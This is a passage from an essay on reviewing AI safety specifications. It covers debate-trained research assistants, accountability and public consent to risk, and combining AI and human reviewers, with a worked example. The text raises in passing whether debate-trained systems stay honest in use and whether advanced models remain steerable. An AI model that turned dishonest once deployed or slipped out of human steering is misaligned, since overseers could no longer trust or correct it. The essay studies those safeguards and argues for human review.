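Another reply is to train AI systems to point out flaws in one another's answers, a method called debate. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for an AI research assistant trained this way. The argument depends on four claims: that the system is good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim is plausible for research, where others can repeat an experiment, but less so for a specification, where a single loophole may cause an accident.

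Ammann wants AI to speed up formal work without people having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. Her thesis leaves open whether developers should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Who may accept the risk

If these problems were solved and AI reviewers found more faults than any person, a hospital that insisted on human review alone would put its patients at unnecessary risk, so the argument for keeping human readers has to be based on something other than accuracy.

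One reason is accountability. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that, nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi sentenced a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Nobody can punish an AI reviewer in a comparable way. This argument is limited, because a court can hold a company responsible for an accident even if nobody there read the safety case. But compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. An official who can stop the system before it causes harm needs to understand the reasons for approving it well enough to reject them.

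Another reason is that accepting a risk is a choice. Suppose the hospital robot could travel more slowly, which would cut the daily chance of a collision from 0.1% to 0.02% but make patients on the wards wait longer for medicines. An AI might calculate both effects perfectly and even predict how a meeting of patients and staff would vote, but without the meeting, the patients would not have agreed to anything.

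Ammann's thesis includes research on how groups with different interests can deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences. The goal is specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A sufficiently good AI could try to predict that without consulting the public. But Ammann also asks which institutions can keep these systems accountable and open to challenge, and that requires people to be able to find out what others have decided for them.

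Airline passengers rely on regulators instead of reading certification documents, which would teach most of them little. Their governments can question a regulator, replace its head or change the standard. A sceptic could argue that the public could likewise rely on accurate AI reviewers without reading safety cases. But to do for the robot what governments do for aircraft, patients' representatives would need a readable account, though not the proof or the detector's code. It would have to cover which harms the specification includes, how likely each is, who is exposed to it, and what would end the approval.

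Human approval doesn't have to replace AI review. Suppose AI reviewers catch 95% of faulty specifications and people catch 40%, independently of each other. If either can block approval, only

0.05 × 0.6 = 3%

of the faulty ones get through, compared with 60% if people review alone. The arrangement also blocks more good specifications, so somebody must be able to dismiss a false alarm. OpenAI's guidelines already require a training team to answer its dissent report. A hospital could apply the same rule to an AI's objection and require the person who overrules it to sign a written reason that patients' representatives can read.
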